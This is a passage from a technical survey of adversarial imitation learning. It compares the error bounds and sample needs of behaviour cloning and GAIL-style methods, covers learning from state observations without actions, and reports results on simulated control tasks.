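Swamy and colleagues proved this in 2021, with 2εH on the right-hand side because their game halves the rewards. The proof doesn't depend on the number of states or the training algorithm, so it covers continuous tasks and any method that solves the game. It requires the learner's policy class to contain the expert's policy and the allowed rewards to include the true one.

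GAIL minimises a divergence instead of an average shortfall, but a similar bound applies. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) uses discounted returns, where 1/(1−γ) acts as the horizon. If the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures is at most ε, the imitation gap is at most of order √ε/(1−γ). The bound for cloning, where ε instead measures the error in predicting actions, is of order √ε/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.99, the horizon factor is 100 for GAIL and 10,000 for cloning. Xu, Li and Yu add that this does not make GAIL better overall.

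A very flexible discriminator can probably express the true reward, but it can also fit chance patterns in a small set of demonstrations. One that can only output constants could not distinguish any policy from the expert's. Xu and colleagues bound the gap by a product of two factors, one that grows as the discriminator class gets poorer and one that grows as it gets richer. In their experiments on three simulated bodies, a moderate penalty that kept the discriminator smooth worked better than no penalty or a heavy one.

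### One mistake in a hundred steps

The classical bound on how far cloning falls short of the expert's total reward is of order εH², where ε is the average rate of wrong actions in the expert's states and H is the number of steps. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, that is 100 points. If a learner has instead solved the game to within 0.01, and ε stands for that error, the bound is εH, or 1 point.

Suppose the humanoid cannot get up after a fall, and a learner copies the expert perfectly except on the first step, where it always lunges. Cloning measures error on the expert's 100 states, where the learner makes one mistake, so ε = 0.01. In an actual run, it falls at once and loses nearly all 100 points. The game measures error on the learner's own run. Under a reward for being upright, the learner falls short of the expert by nearly 1 per step, so it is far from solving the game. To reduce its game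 error to 0.01, it would have to fall at the start of only one run in a hundred, losing about one point per run on average. Swamy and colleagues use a cliff with the same structure to prove that neither bound can improve by more than a constant factor.

Most cloned policies lose less than this. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal version of the argument in which the learner errs with probability ε at every step and earns nothing from its first error onward. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1) and loses the remaining H−t+1 points. For ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the expected loss is about 37 of the 100 points.

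The comparison of 100 with 1 also makes the game look better than it is, because ε is a rate of wrong actions in one bound and a shortfall per step in the other. The learner that loses 37 points has a game error of 0.37, so the game's bound for it is also 37. Playing the game makes the training objective reflect how many points a mistake loses, but it doesn't reduce that loss. Swamy and colleagues prove that when recovery is impossible, an action error of κ can still lose on the order of κH² points, so to keep its game error small, a learner must make mistakes less often as the task gets longer. They conclude that matching rewards is no "silver bullet" for such problems.

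The game also has the exponential search problem of inverse reinforcement learning. In the worst case, its learner may have to search |A|^H paths, while cloning makes only H separate choices among |A| actions.

### With a single demonstration

The bounds so far treat the expert's frequencies as known. In practice the learner must estimate them from N demonstrations, and the usual approach adds the estimation error to the bound. This gives a guarantee of order H√(|S||A|/N) for |S| states and |A| actions, which is useless when N is small. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) also points out that the 2020 analysis of GAIL implicitly assumes known dynamics, and that its error falls like 1/√N, whereas cloning's falls like 1/N. Cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many demonstrations at the 1/√N rate, compared with ten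 times as many at the 1/N rate.

Yet adversarial methods do well with very little data. In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated one-legged hopper from one expert trajectory and varied the length of the task. In their adversarial method, TV-AIL, the second player can choose any reward between −1 and 1, as in the two-state humanoid example.

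| Steps per run | Imitation gap, cloning | Imitation gap, TV-AIL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 16 |
| 500 | 571 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,241 | −32 |

(Means of five runs. A negative gap means that the learner scored above the expert.)

To explain this, Xu and colleagues study tasks with "good" and "bad" states. The expert's action keeps the learner in the good states and can lead to any of them. Any other action leaves the learner in bad states for the rest of the run. They prove that TV-AIL then takes the expert's action in every good state at every step except the last, including in good states that never appear in the demonstrations. The expected gap is at most a constant, however long the task is.

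A two-step example shows how the learner can find the right action in a state it has no data for. Runs start in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, but both recorded runs start in state 1. At the second step, one recording is in state 1 and the other in state 2. Cloning has no data for state 2 at the first step, so it picks between two actions at random there. It errs in a quarter of runs and loses two points each time, for a gap of 0.5. For TV-AIL, the choice in state 2 doesn't affect the mismatch at the first step, since the recordings contain neither action there. But the wrong action leads to the bad state at the second step, and the recordings contain only good states at that step. Minimizing the mismatch at the second step therefore requires the right action at the first, so the gap is zero.

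On a 20-state task of this type with 1,000 steps and one demonstration, cloning fell short by 999 points and TV-AIL by 0.7. GAIL and the two older apprenticeship methods performed about as well as TV-AIL. The experiment used no neural networks, so their ability to generalise doesn't explain the advantage.

The task's structure matters a great deal, though. Xu and colleagues also construct tasks in which every state leads only to itself, so later steps carry no information about earlier choices, and TV-AIL's worst-case gap again grows in proportion to H. Their proofs also assume known dynamics, although the researchers expect similar results when the learner can estimate its own frequencies accurately by practising. Walking and hopping resemble the favourable case because a fall usually ends the run.

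### Cloning without the quadratic penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that much of cloning's bad reputation comes from how earlier analyses counted its errors. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which sums log(1/π(a|s)) over the expert's actions and is already used to train many systems, including language models.

The argument counts mistakes per run instead of per step. Let p be the probability that the learner disagrees with a deterministic expert at least once in a run. The two pass through the same states until they first disagree, so p is the same whether measured on the expert's runs or the learner's. The learner earns the same reward as the expert if they never disagree, and loses at most R, the largest possible total reward, if they do. The gap in expected reward is therefore at most R × p, with no extra factor of H for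 drifting off course. The learner that always lunges on the first step has an error rate of 1% per step but 100% per run, and the per-run rate correctly predicts that it fails.

The logarithmic loss controls p because the sum over a run is the negative log of the probability that the learner would have made all of the expert's choices. With N demonstrations and a finite set Π of candidate policies, the gap is, with probability at least 1−δ, no more than

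8R × log(2|Π|/δ)/N

If every step can earn a point, then R = H and the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to H, rather than H² as in the older bound. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 then takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times as much.

The result requires that the set Π contain the expert's policy, that the expert be deterministic, and that the policy share its parameters across time steps, as one network used throughout a run does. With separate parameters for every step, log|Π| grows with H, and the dependence on H is quadratic again. If the expert acts randomly, the error in general falls only like 1/√N, and the number of demonstrations needed can again grow like H².

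Foster and colleagues also prove that, for any number of demonstrations, there is a task with two states and two actions on which every imitation algorithm has a gap of at least order H/N, even if it knows the dynamics and can ask the expert what to do. So no adversarial method can improve on cloning's dependence on H and N across all tasks that meet the conditions, although one can still do much better on particular tasks.

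The prediction was tested on a simulated walker and an Atari game, with rewards scaled so that the expert's average total was at most 1. The gap between the cloned policy's average total reward and the expert's did not grow with the horizon. The learner's network had the same architecture as the expert's, so it could represent the expert's policy.

This result is compatible with cloning's collapse on long hopper runs, because the hopper learner had one demonstration and the new bound guarantees nothing with so little data. Even with two candidate policies and δ = 0.1, the bound exceeds R until there are 30 demonstrations. The constants are probably loose, but the two results still apply to different situations. Cloning can handle long tasks when it has enough data and a suitable network, while adversarial training can work with far fewer demonstrations if later states reveal earlier mistakes.

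### What interaction still buys

Foster and colleagues expect interaction to help in practice, and they identify several cases where it could. In one, the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, and under a common measure of this mismatch, the extra factor of H returns for ordinary cloning. In another, the expert's first action is complicated, but a wrong choice is easy to correct on the next step. A learner that can ask the expert about its own mistakes needs to learn only the correction, whereas an offline learner has to learn the complicated choice.

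*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that visits states under its own policy and asks for the expert's action there. They prove that this learner only has to represent the expert's value function, meaning the return the expert would get after each action. That function can be much simpler than the expert's policy, for instance when the expert makes elaborate choices between equally good actions. They also show that, under the same assumption, any offline method needs an amount of data that scales with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policies. In their experiments, the advantage of interaction was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

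GAIL's learner practises in the environment but never queries the expert, so these benefits do not automatically carry over. Viano and colleagues also prove that being able to represent the reward is not, in general, enough for efficient imitation. This doesn't contradict the guarantee for a solved game, because that guarantee doesn't cover how much data and practice are needed to solve the game.

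Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, address GAIL's kind of interaction directly. Their algorithm, MB-AIL, fits a model of the dynamics to the learner's own experience and updates an adversarial reward. It then plans with the most favourable model that the experience still allows. With the total reward of a run scaled to at most 1, the main terms in the cost of reaching a gap of ε are

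- demonstrations: σ_E² log|F|/ε²
- practice runs: σ² d log|M|/ε²

where F is the set of allowed rewards, M is the set of candidate models and d measures how hard the dynamics are to explore. The variance of the expert's return is σ_E², and σ² is the largest variance for any policy the planner might choose. Bounds that scale with a variance like this are "second-order" bounds. They show that imitation gets cheaper as the outcomes become more predictable.

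Li and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs on the order of σ_E²/ε² demonstrations on their hardest examples, so the number MB-AIL needs is within a factor of log|F| of the best possible. Their lower bound on practice is of order σ² (log|M|)² e^(−N)/ε², and they describe MB-AIL as optimal in its use of practice, up to logarithmic factors, when demonstrations are scarce. But the factor e^(−N) makes the bound about 22,000 times smaller with ten demonstrations than with none, so it is only a weak limit on how much practice a learner needs once it has a moderate number of demonstrations.

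The bounds also give a way to choose between the two approaches. Cloning needs enough demonstrations to pick out a policy, a number that grows with log|Π|, while the adversarial learner needs enough to pick out a reward, which grows with log|F|. If the policy is complicated and the reward is simple, the adversarial learner needs fewer. With only one possible reward, it needs none. Cloning has the advantage when a deterministic expert acts in a random environment, because the number of demonstrations it needs then grows like 1/ε, while the number MB-AIL needs grows like 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, those factors are 100 and 10,000. Cloning only has to copy the expert's action in each state, but the adversarial learner must estimate how often the expert visits each state, which varies by chance from run to run.

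In experiments with 64 demonstrations and three random seeds, a neural-network version of MB-AIL scored 5,816 on a simulated humanoid, against 5,885 for the expert. GAIL scored 1,614 and cloning 343. The adversarial methods' scores were closer together on the hopper and the walker, and all of them beat cloning. GAIL's low humanoid score contrasts with its success on the humanoid in 2016.

### Do the alternating updates converge?

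All of this assumes that training gets near a solution. The standard proof that it does uses no-regret learning. A player has no regret if, over many rounds, its average result approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. Swamy and colleagues show that if one player learns this way and the other always plays its best response, they reach an approximate saddle point in a number of rounds polynomial in H, 1/ε and the logarithms of the numbers of states and actions. The analysis covers finite states and unrestricted policies, and it counts each best response as a single operation, even though computing one may mean solving a whole reinforcement learning problem.

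Unless the game includes an entropy bonus, convergence here means only that the average policy over rounds gets close to a solution. A policy that keeps giving best responses typically keeps changing, like the walker that switches between left-foot and right-foot starts.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, analyse a scheme closer to GAIL, in which the policy takes a limited step and the reward player then responds. For finite states and actions, they bound the gap after K rounds by a sum of four terms. One reflects the limited number of demonstrations, and another depends on the size of the policy's steps. The other two shrink as training goes on, and measure how far the first policy is from the expert's and how inaccurate the first reward is for comparing the two policies.

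This helps to explain why starting GAIL from a cloned policy, as Ho and Ermon suggested, has disappointed in practice. Later experiments found that the cloned policy usually deteriorates early in adversarial training and loses most of its benefit. According to the bound, cloning reduces the policy's initial error but not the reward's. The reward still starts out random, and training on it soon degrades even a good policy.

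Xu and colleagues propose to initialise the reward from the cloned policy as well. If the expert maximises return plus entropy, then

log π_E(a|s) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')] − V(s)

where V is the expert's value function, including the entropy bonus. The V terms cancel from one step to the next, apart from the value at the start, which is the same for every policy. So log π_E ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, and the log of the cloned policy is an estimate of it. They prove a better bound than for adversarial training without pretraining, under additional assumptions, and their method also did better than existing ones in experiments.

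The fastest rate so far is the 1/K + 1/N of Zhou and colleagues, which holds for a game with penalties on both players, not for the ordinary imitation gap. The penalties make the objective curve more sharply around its solution, which reduces the effect of sampling noise, but they also move the solution. In the one-state example, the expert chooses action 1 with probability 0.8. With both penalty strengths set to 1, equal weight on expert and learner data in the reward penalty, and a uniform reference policy, the exact solution of the penalised game chooses action 1 with probability about 0.66. This solution has zero error in the penalised game, but if the true reward is one point for action 1, its imitation gap is 0.14, and no amount of data will reduce it.

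Weaker penalties bring the solution closer to the expert. A policy penalty of 0.1 gives a probability of about 0.78. But the constants in the bound grow as the penalties shrink, so one cannot remove the penalties and keep the fast rate.

None of these theorems covers everyday practice, where engineers usually train deep networks with noisy gradients and keep a recent policy. But they suggest why averaging, small steps and entropy bonuses help.

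### When several agents interact

Even perfect matching has a limit if other agents can change their behaviour. In a game with several players, a Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Suppose the experts play an equilibrium and the learners reproduce their joint state-action occupancy measure exactly. Each learner then earns what its expert earned, as long as the other learners keep to their learned policies. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) examines what happens when one of them changes its policy.

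Suppose two delivery robots in a narrow corridor are trained on experts who always keep to the right. An expert would not give way if the other robot cut across, so cutting across gains nothing. But the recordings contain no examples of this, because at equilibrium no expert cuts across. A learned robot might give way instead. The other robot can then gain by cutting across every time, even though the learned robots matched every frequency in the data.

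Bergerault and colleagues prove that when the experts leave some states unvisited, a player's gain from deviating can be proportional to the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), even with exact matching. This is the worst case, up to a constant factor. If the experts visit every state, exactly matching states and actions recovers their policies, which removes the problem. Matching states alone doesn't guarantee that the policies are recovered, even if the experts visit every state.

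A guarantee is also possible if each expert's policy is best whatever the others do. For n players with a cloning error of ε, the gain from deviating is then at most of order nε/(1−γ)². The corridor robots don't meet this condition, because the best way for each to move depends on what the other does.

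## What does a discriminator without actions match, and what does it miss?

A motion-capture recording of somebody walking contains the position of every joint but not the commands that moved the joints, and videos lack these commands too. GAIL cannot use such recordings because its discriminator takes the expert's actions as input along with the states. The simplest fix is to remove the actions from that input. The learner still chooses actions and improves by reinforcement learning, but its reward now depends only on the states it reaches.

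The discriminator can judge single states:

min over π, max over D: E_{π_E}[log D(s)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s))] − λH(π)

or transitions from one state to the next:

min over π, max over D: E_{π_E}[log D(s,s')] + E_π[log(1 − D(s,s'))] − λH(π)

As in GAIL, if the discriminator is optimal, training the policy minimises a Jensen-Shannon divergence, apart from the entropy bonus. Here the divergence is between the policy's and the expert's occupancy measures over states s or transitions (s,s').

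### GAIfO

*Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* matched single states in 2017. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, matched state transitions (s,s') instead and named the method GAIfO. They repeat Ho and Ermon's derivation with costs c(s,s') in place of c(s,a), and the same regulariser produces a classifier's objective. The main difference is that several policies can share an occupancy measure over (s,s'), whereas one over (s,a) belongs to a single policy. Torabi and colleagues accept this because they want the learner to have the same effect on the environment as the expert, even if it takes different actions.

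They also omit the entropy bonus, which leaves a gap in their argument that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning gives the same transitions as the game. If the learner can match the expert, a constant cost is one of the optimal costs, and every policy is optimal for a constant cost. The game doesn't have this problem because its solution is defined by matching the expert.

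Training repeats GAIL's three steps with transitions instead of state-action pairs, so the policy's reward is −log(1 − D(s,s')). The original paper labels the classes the other way round. With images, one frame doesn't show speed, so the policy receives the last four frames and the discriminator receives three consecutive frames.

Torabi and colleagues tested GAIfO in the PyBullet simulator on tasks that included balancing a double pendulum, swinging up a single one, hopping and walking. They averaged over ten trials and compared it with three other methods:

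- Behavioural cloning from observation (BCO) learns to guess which action caused a transition, labels the expert's transitions with its guesses and then clones them.
- Time-contrastive networks (TCN) reward the learner for being close to the demonstration at each time step, in a learned representation.
- GAIL had the expert's actions, which the others did not.

GAIfO did about as well as GAIL and usually far better than BCO and TCN. BCO was good at balancing the double pendulum but failed at the swing-up, hopping and walking, probably because its errors accumulated. TCN did badly throughout, perhaps because it requires the learner's timing to match the demonstration's. When it learned from images, GAIfO fell short of the expert but matched a policy that TRPO had trained from images on the true reward. This suggests that using images limited GAIfO more than the missing actions did.

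### Single states and transitions

On a ring of four squares, each walk starts on a random square and the expert always moves clockwise. Averaged over walks, a learner that always moves anticlockwise spends a quarter of its time on each square, just like the expert, and so does a learner that never moves. For both learners, the best D(s) is ½ everywhere and the divergence is zero, so neither gets any signal to change.

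A discriminator that sees transitions can tell the two walkers apart perfectly. The expert's transitions are 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 and 4→1, and the anticlockwise learner makes the reverse of each, so the two sets don't overlap. D(s,s') is 1 on the expert's transitions and 0 on the learner's. Each of the two KL terms is log 2, so the divergence is 2 log 2 ≈ 1.386, its maximum. Burnwal and colleagues make the same point with a circle and call it a severe limitation of matching states.

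A fixed starting square would help D(s) only slightly. If every walk starts on square 1, the expert reaches square 2 a little earlier than the learner, and discounting gives earlier visits more weight. With γ = 0.99, the best D(s) on square 2 is then 0.505, and noise could easily hide the difference from 0.5.

How much D(s) misses depends on what the state contains. The humanoid's state includes its joint speeds, so a single state can show whether it is walking forwards or backwards, but the squares contain no information about the direction of movement.

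In *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025), Han, Bao and colleagues used a single 12-second recording of a small car driving round a track as the demonstration. It contained the car's position and its speed relative to its own body, but not its heading, so a single state didn't show which way round the car was going. They therefore used D(s,s'), but the learners still sometimes drove the wrong way during training. The recorded states were 50 milliseconds apart, in which time a car at the expert's average speed moves about five centimetres, and Han and colleagues suspect that measurement noise blurred the order of neighbouring states. A transition shows the direction of travel only if the movement between samples is large compared with the noise.

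One method replaces the policy network with a planner, which simulates many short action sequences and scores them with the learned reward. On a real car, over its best five laps, it stayed within 0.17 metres of the expert's path on average, compared with 0.56 metres for a policy trained with GAIL on the same kind of transitions.

### Same effect, different action

Transitions still don't show how the learner brought about the change. A person can take the same step with relaxed muscles or with opposing muscles tensed. *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) mentions robot hands with redundant joints, where countless combinations of forces produce the same change of pose.

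Suppose a relaxed action that uses 1 unit of energy and a tense action that uses 5 always lead to the same next state. The expert chooses them with probabilities (0.8, 0.2) and uses 1.8 units on average. A learner that chooses them with probabilities (0.5, 0.5) uses 3. The expert's and learner's state transitions are identical, so D(s,s') is ½ and both actions get the same reward. The learner could switch entirely to the tense action and use 5 units without changing its reward.

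This limits the guarantee for a solved game, which holds only if the second player can choose the true reward. If the true reward includes energy use, no function of (s,s') can express it here. Kidambi, Chang and Sun (2021) point out in *MobILE* that, without further assumptions, learning to optimise an action-dependent cost from states alone is impossible, even with more demonstrations.

### The exact loss

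Yang and colleagues derived how much a transition discriminator misses, using the KL divergence. Let the occupancy measures sum to one, and write ρ(s,a,s') for the frequency with which a policy is in s, takes a and lands in s'. There are two ways to factor it:

ρ(s,a,s') = ρ(s,a) × P(s'|s,a) = ρ(s,s') × ρ(a|s,s')

Here ρ(a|s,s') is the probability that a was the action behind a given transition, also called the inverse dynamics. Now take the ratio of the learner's frequency to the expert's. In the first factorisation P cancels, provided that both act under the same dynamics, so the KL divergence over triples equals the one over (s,a). In the second, the log of the ratio splits into two parts. Averaging over the learner's data gives

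KL over (s,a) = KL over (s,s') + E_π[ KL(ρ_π(a|s,s') ‖ ρ_E(a|s,s')) ]

The last term, the inverse dynamics disagreement, measures how differently the learner and the expert produce the same transitions. It is never negative, so matching state-action pairs also matches transitions, but matching transitions does not necessarily match state-action pairs.

The same method gives the additional loss from matching single states instead of pairs. The KL divergence over (s,s') equals the KL divergence over s plus the average divergence between the next-state distributions from each state. On the ring, the walkers differ only in this last term.

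If the dynamics are deterministic and each action in a state leads to a different next state, the transition determines the action. Both inverse models put probability 1 on the same action, so their disagreement is zero and D(s,s') loses no information. The next table shows this case and two others, with action probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) for the expert and (0.5, 0.5) for the learner. The KL divergence over actions is 0.223 in all three cases.

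| What the two actions do | KL visible in transitions | Inverse dynamics disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lead to different states | 0.223 | 0 |
| Lead to different states, but swap outcomes one time in ten | 0.131 | 0.092 |
| Lead to the same state | 0 | 0.223 |

In the second row, with occasional slips, the expert reaches the first state with probability 0.74, and only the (0.8, 0.2) policy does the same. The slips make policies harder to tell apart, but a learner that matches the transitions exactly still recovers the expert's policy. In the third row, every policy produces the same transitions as the expert, so matching them can't identify the expert's policy.

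Han and colleagues give a similar account of when a policy is identifiable, meaning that the data determine it uniquely. It is identifiable when transitions are deterministic and invertible, but a range of policies may fit when transitions are many-to-one or random. The slipping example shows that randomness alone need not create this ambiguity, which arises when two different mixtures of actions produce the same distribution of outcomes. For example, a third action that leads to each state half the time would be indistinguishable from an even mixture of the first two.

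Han and colleagues add that inverse reinforcement learning is already ambiguous and that missing actions make the ambiguity worse. In their idealised planner, actions with the same expected cost keep the relative probabilities they had in the previous policy, so the choice between them depends on the policy the planner started from, not on the expert.

Guessing the expert's actions, as BCO does, doesn't solve this. By Bayes' rule, ρ(a|s,s') is proportional to P(s'|s,a) × π(a|s), so it depends on the policy that produced the data. In the energy example, an inverse model trained on a learner that picks evenly would assign 50% to each action, whatever the expert did. Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*, conclude that such a model offers no general guarantee without the expert's actions.

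The identity is exact for the KL divergence. GAIfO uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and Yang and colleagues prove that the same relation holds there up to an error that goes to zero as the learner's transitions approach the expert's.

### Penalising the disagreement

The learner cannot compute the disagreement because it depends on the expert's unknown actions. Yang and colleagues prove that, once the transitions match, the disagreement is at most a constant minus the entropy of the learner's state-action occupancy. Their method, IDDM, therefore adds two bonuses to GAIfO, one for varied actions and one for varied states.

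This is a hedge, since the bonuses contain no information about the expert's choices. In the energy example, the entropy bonus favours (0.5, 0.5), which isn't the expert's policy but has a disagreement of 0.223, compared with log 5 ≈ 1.609 for always choosing the tense action. If the expert never takes one of the actions, the constant is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

The first test of the idea used a grid maze with several versions of each move. The original version subtracted 1 point, every alternative subtracted 5, and reaching the goal added 100. The last row of the table is calculated for a learner that takes 14 moves and picks evenly among the versions.

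| Versions of each move | 1 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 86.0 | 70.4 | 68.7 | 69 |
| GAIfO | 86.8 | 55.7 | 48.3 | 28.3 |
| IDDM | 87.3 | 65.0 | 56.0 | 49.0 |
| Even choice (calculated) | 86 | 58 | 44 | 35 |

When each move has only one version, the methods score equally well, as the theory predicts. When moves have more than one version, GAIfO scores roughly what it would by choosing evenly among them, as expected if its reward doesn't distinguish them. IDDM scores higher than that, and it is unclear why, because nothing in its objective favours the higher-scoring version.

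On simulated bodies the gains were much larger. Yang and colleagues also ran a variant of GAIfO with single states.

| Task | GAIfO with D(s) | GAIfO with D(s,s') | IDDM | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 1,089 | 4,241 | 9,360 | 9,175 | 9,319 |
| Hopper | 1,023 | 1,021 | 3,301 | 3,250 | 3,646 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,897 | 3,955 | 5,699 | 6,279 | 5,989 |
| Ant | −5,062 | −1,415 | 2,800 | 5,509 | 5,747 |

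Discriminators that saw transitions did better than those that saw single states on three of these four tasks, and equally well on the hopper. GAIfO did far worse than GAIL here, although the two were roughly level in the original experiments. Yang and colleagues suggest the results differ because they used a different physics simulator, MuJoCo, and trained their own experts.

Inverse dynamics disagreement probably doesn't explain most of the gap. These simulators are deterministic, and different joint torques usually produce different movements, so the disagreement should be small. The comparison also gave GAIL an entropy bonus that GAIfO lacked. On HalfCheetah, adding a small bonus for varied actions, but not the one for varied states, raised the score from 3,955 to 4,658, about 40% of IDDM's full improvement. Better exploration or steadier training could account for much of the rest. The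 maze experiment is cleaner evidence for the theory because only the number of equivalent actions changed.

### Matching one step at a time

Both D(s) and D(s,s') average over the whole run, so they don't record when the learner was in each state. Sun and colleagues keep the order by splitting the problem into a separate game for each time step. Their algorithm, forward adversarial imitation learning (FAIL), works through the run from the start:

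1. Fix the policies already learned for the earlier steps, and use them to reach step h.
2. Take a random action there and record the next state. Repeat many times.
3. Find a policy for step h under which the distribution of next states is as close as possible to the expert's at step h+1. A discriminator chooses the function of the state on which they differ most.
4. Move on to the next step.

Data from random actions is enough to evaluate any candidate policy, because the algorithm can weight each recorded outcome by how often the candidate would have taken the action that led to it.

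For runs of H steps with a cost between 0 and 1 at the end, Sun and colleagues prove that the gap to the expert is at most of order H²(ε + ε_B), using a number of runs on the order of

H |A| log(|Π||F|/δ)/ε²

where Π is the set of policies for a step, F the set of discriminators and δ the chance of failure. The number of distinct states does not appear, which matters when each state is an image. The term ε_B depends on the discriminators. Take any function in the set and compute its expected value one step earlier, under the expert. If the set doesn't contain something close to the result, ε_B is large, and more data will not remove it.

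Enlarging the set of discriminators reduces ε_B but eventually makes learning impossible. With a vast number of possible images, two batches of data from the same expert would share no images, so an unrestricted discriminator would separate them perfectly. Sun and colleagues show that ε_B disappears in some special cases, for instance when the dynamics and the expert's policy vary smoothly with the state and the discriminators are suitably smooth.

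State sequences can also remove the exponential search that makes ordinary reinforcement learning hard. A tree with 20 levels and two branches at every fork has over half a million tips. If only one tip has a reward, a learner that gets no other feedback may have to try a large share of them. A learner that has seen the states on the expert's path can try a branch at each fork and check whether it arrived at the expert's next state. Sun and colleagues prove that a number of runs proportional to the number of levels, H, is then enough, whereas reinforcement learning needs a number that grows like 2^H.

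The FAIL paper compared its method with a version of GAIL whose discriminator received single states, over ten random seeds. FAIL was clearly better on two reaching tasks that gave a reward only for getting to the target, where the order of states matters most. On a simulated swimmer, with runs twice as long, GAIL sometimes won. FAIL has to learn a new policy for every step and cannot share data between steps, so it needs more data and training as tasks get longer.

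### Why the learner must explore

Even with unlimited demonstrations, a learner that doesn't see the expert's actions still has to discover which actions lead to the states the expert reaches. For example, a machine might have 1,000 levers, one of which turns on a light 60% of the time and the others 50%, and the expert always pulls the best one. A single demonstration that includes the action identifies that lever, but a learner that sees only the light learns just that 60% is possible and has to find the lever by trying.

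Kidambi and colleagues prove a lower bound for this kind of problem. With |A| actions and T practice runs, there are tasks on which any algorithm's total shortfall is at least of order √(|A|T), even with infinitely many expert states. Bringing the average shortfall down to ε on these tasks therefore takes at least on the order of |A|/ε² runs. The data that cloning needs grows only with a power of log|A| (log 1,000 is about 7), so its dependence on the number of actions is exponentially weaker.

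The total shortfall also depends on how the learner explores. In such lever problems, the shortfall after T runs is of order T^(2/3) if the learner tries random actions on a fixed schedule, and √T if it directs its trials to actions whose rewards are uncertain. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 against 1,000 after a million runs. GAIfO has no exploration strategy beyond the randomness of its policy. Torabi, Geiger and colleagues (2019) write in *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* that adversarial methods of this kind often need too many demonstrations and training iterations for physical robots.

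MobILE, the algorithm of Kidambi and colleagues, explores deliberately. It fits a model of the dynamics to the learner's own experience and plays the imitation game inside that model, with the cost

f(s) − b(s,a)

where f is the discriminator's function and b is a bonus that is large where the model is uncertain. In unfamiliar regions the bonus cancels the penalty for being unlike the expert, so the learner goes there and collects data. As the model improves, the bonus shrinks and the full penalty returns. In practice, the bonus is proportional to how much two neural networks disagree about the next state.

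On five control tasks, with ten expert trajectories on all but one, MobILE matched or beat cloning and GAIL, which were both given the expert's actions, and consistently did better than GAIfO. Without the bonus, it learned more slowly or failed. These results are much better than the lower bound might suggest, probably because similar motor commands have similar effects on a simulated body. The learner therefore also gets information about neighbouring actions from each trial, which the 1,000 levers don't allow because they have no such structure.

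## When is it better to leave the expert's actions out?

Including the expert's actions can't do any harm if the learner and the expert share the same dynamics, data is unlimited and training solves the game exactly, because a learner that matches the expert's state-action pairs also matches its transitions. Leaving the actions out can therefore be better only when practice differs from this ideal case. The demonstrations may lack actions, or the same actions may have different effects on the learner's body. A discriminator that sees actions may also distinguish the learner from the expert by unimportant differences in control style, and a human operator's actions may be too erratic to copy.

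### When nobody recorded the actions

When demonstrations don't include the expert's actions, the discriminator has to work without them. Torabi and colleagues hoped that learning from states alone would make large collections of data, such as internet videos, usable for imitation. Motion data also lacks actions, so *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) adapted a discriminator designed for state-action pairs to use state transitions instead.

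Engineers sometimes reconstruct the actions from the states, but this adds little information. For *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) recorded 27 minutes of people playing Klask, a tabletop game, on a robot that moves the players' pegs with magnets under the board. They computed each action as the change in a peg's position divided by the time step. Such an action contains almost nothing that isn't already in two consecutive states, so a discriminator that receives it is closer to D(s,s') than to GAIL with real motor commands.

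How much performance drops without the expert's actions depends heavily on the algorithm. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues, 2026) compared several methods that learn from states on five simulated control tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, GAIfO averaged 0.66. OPOLO, an adversarial method that reuses old experience, averaged 0.99. UfO, the method the paper introduces, averaged 1.02. UfO learns a model of the dynamics and trains the policy to choose actions for which the model predicts the expert's next state, then adds a short adversarial stage. On HalfCheetah, a running task, GAIfO scored 0.23 and UfO scored 1.05.

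A low score for GAIfO is therefore weak evidence that the expert's actions are necessary. But Gavenski and colleagues did not test any method that had those actions, and they trained on 700 expert trajectories, far more than most imitation experiments use. With only ten trajectories, UfO performed worse than the expert on HalfCheetah, though OPOLO did not.

### Comparisons with the actions available

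The largest direct comparison is by Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, who trained more than 500,000 agents. They used ten combinations of task and dataset:

- five simulated walking and running bodies, with demonstrations from a reinforcement learning agent
- three tasks for a simulated five-fingered hand (turning a pen, opening a door and hammering a nail), also with demonstrations from a reinforcement learning agent
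- the door and hammer tasks again, with human demonstrations.

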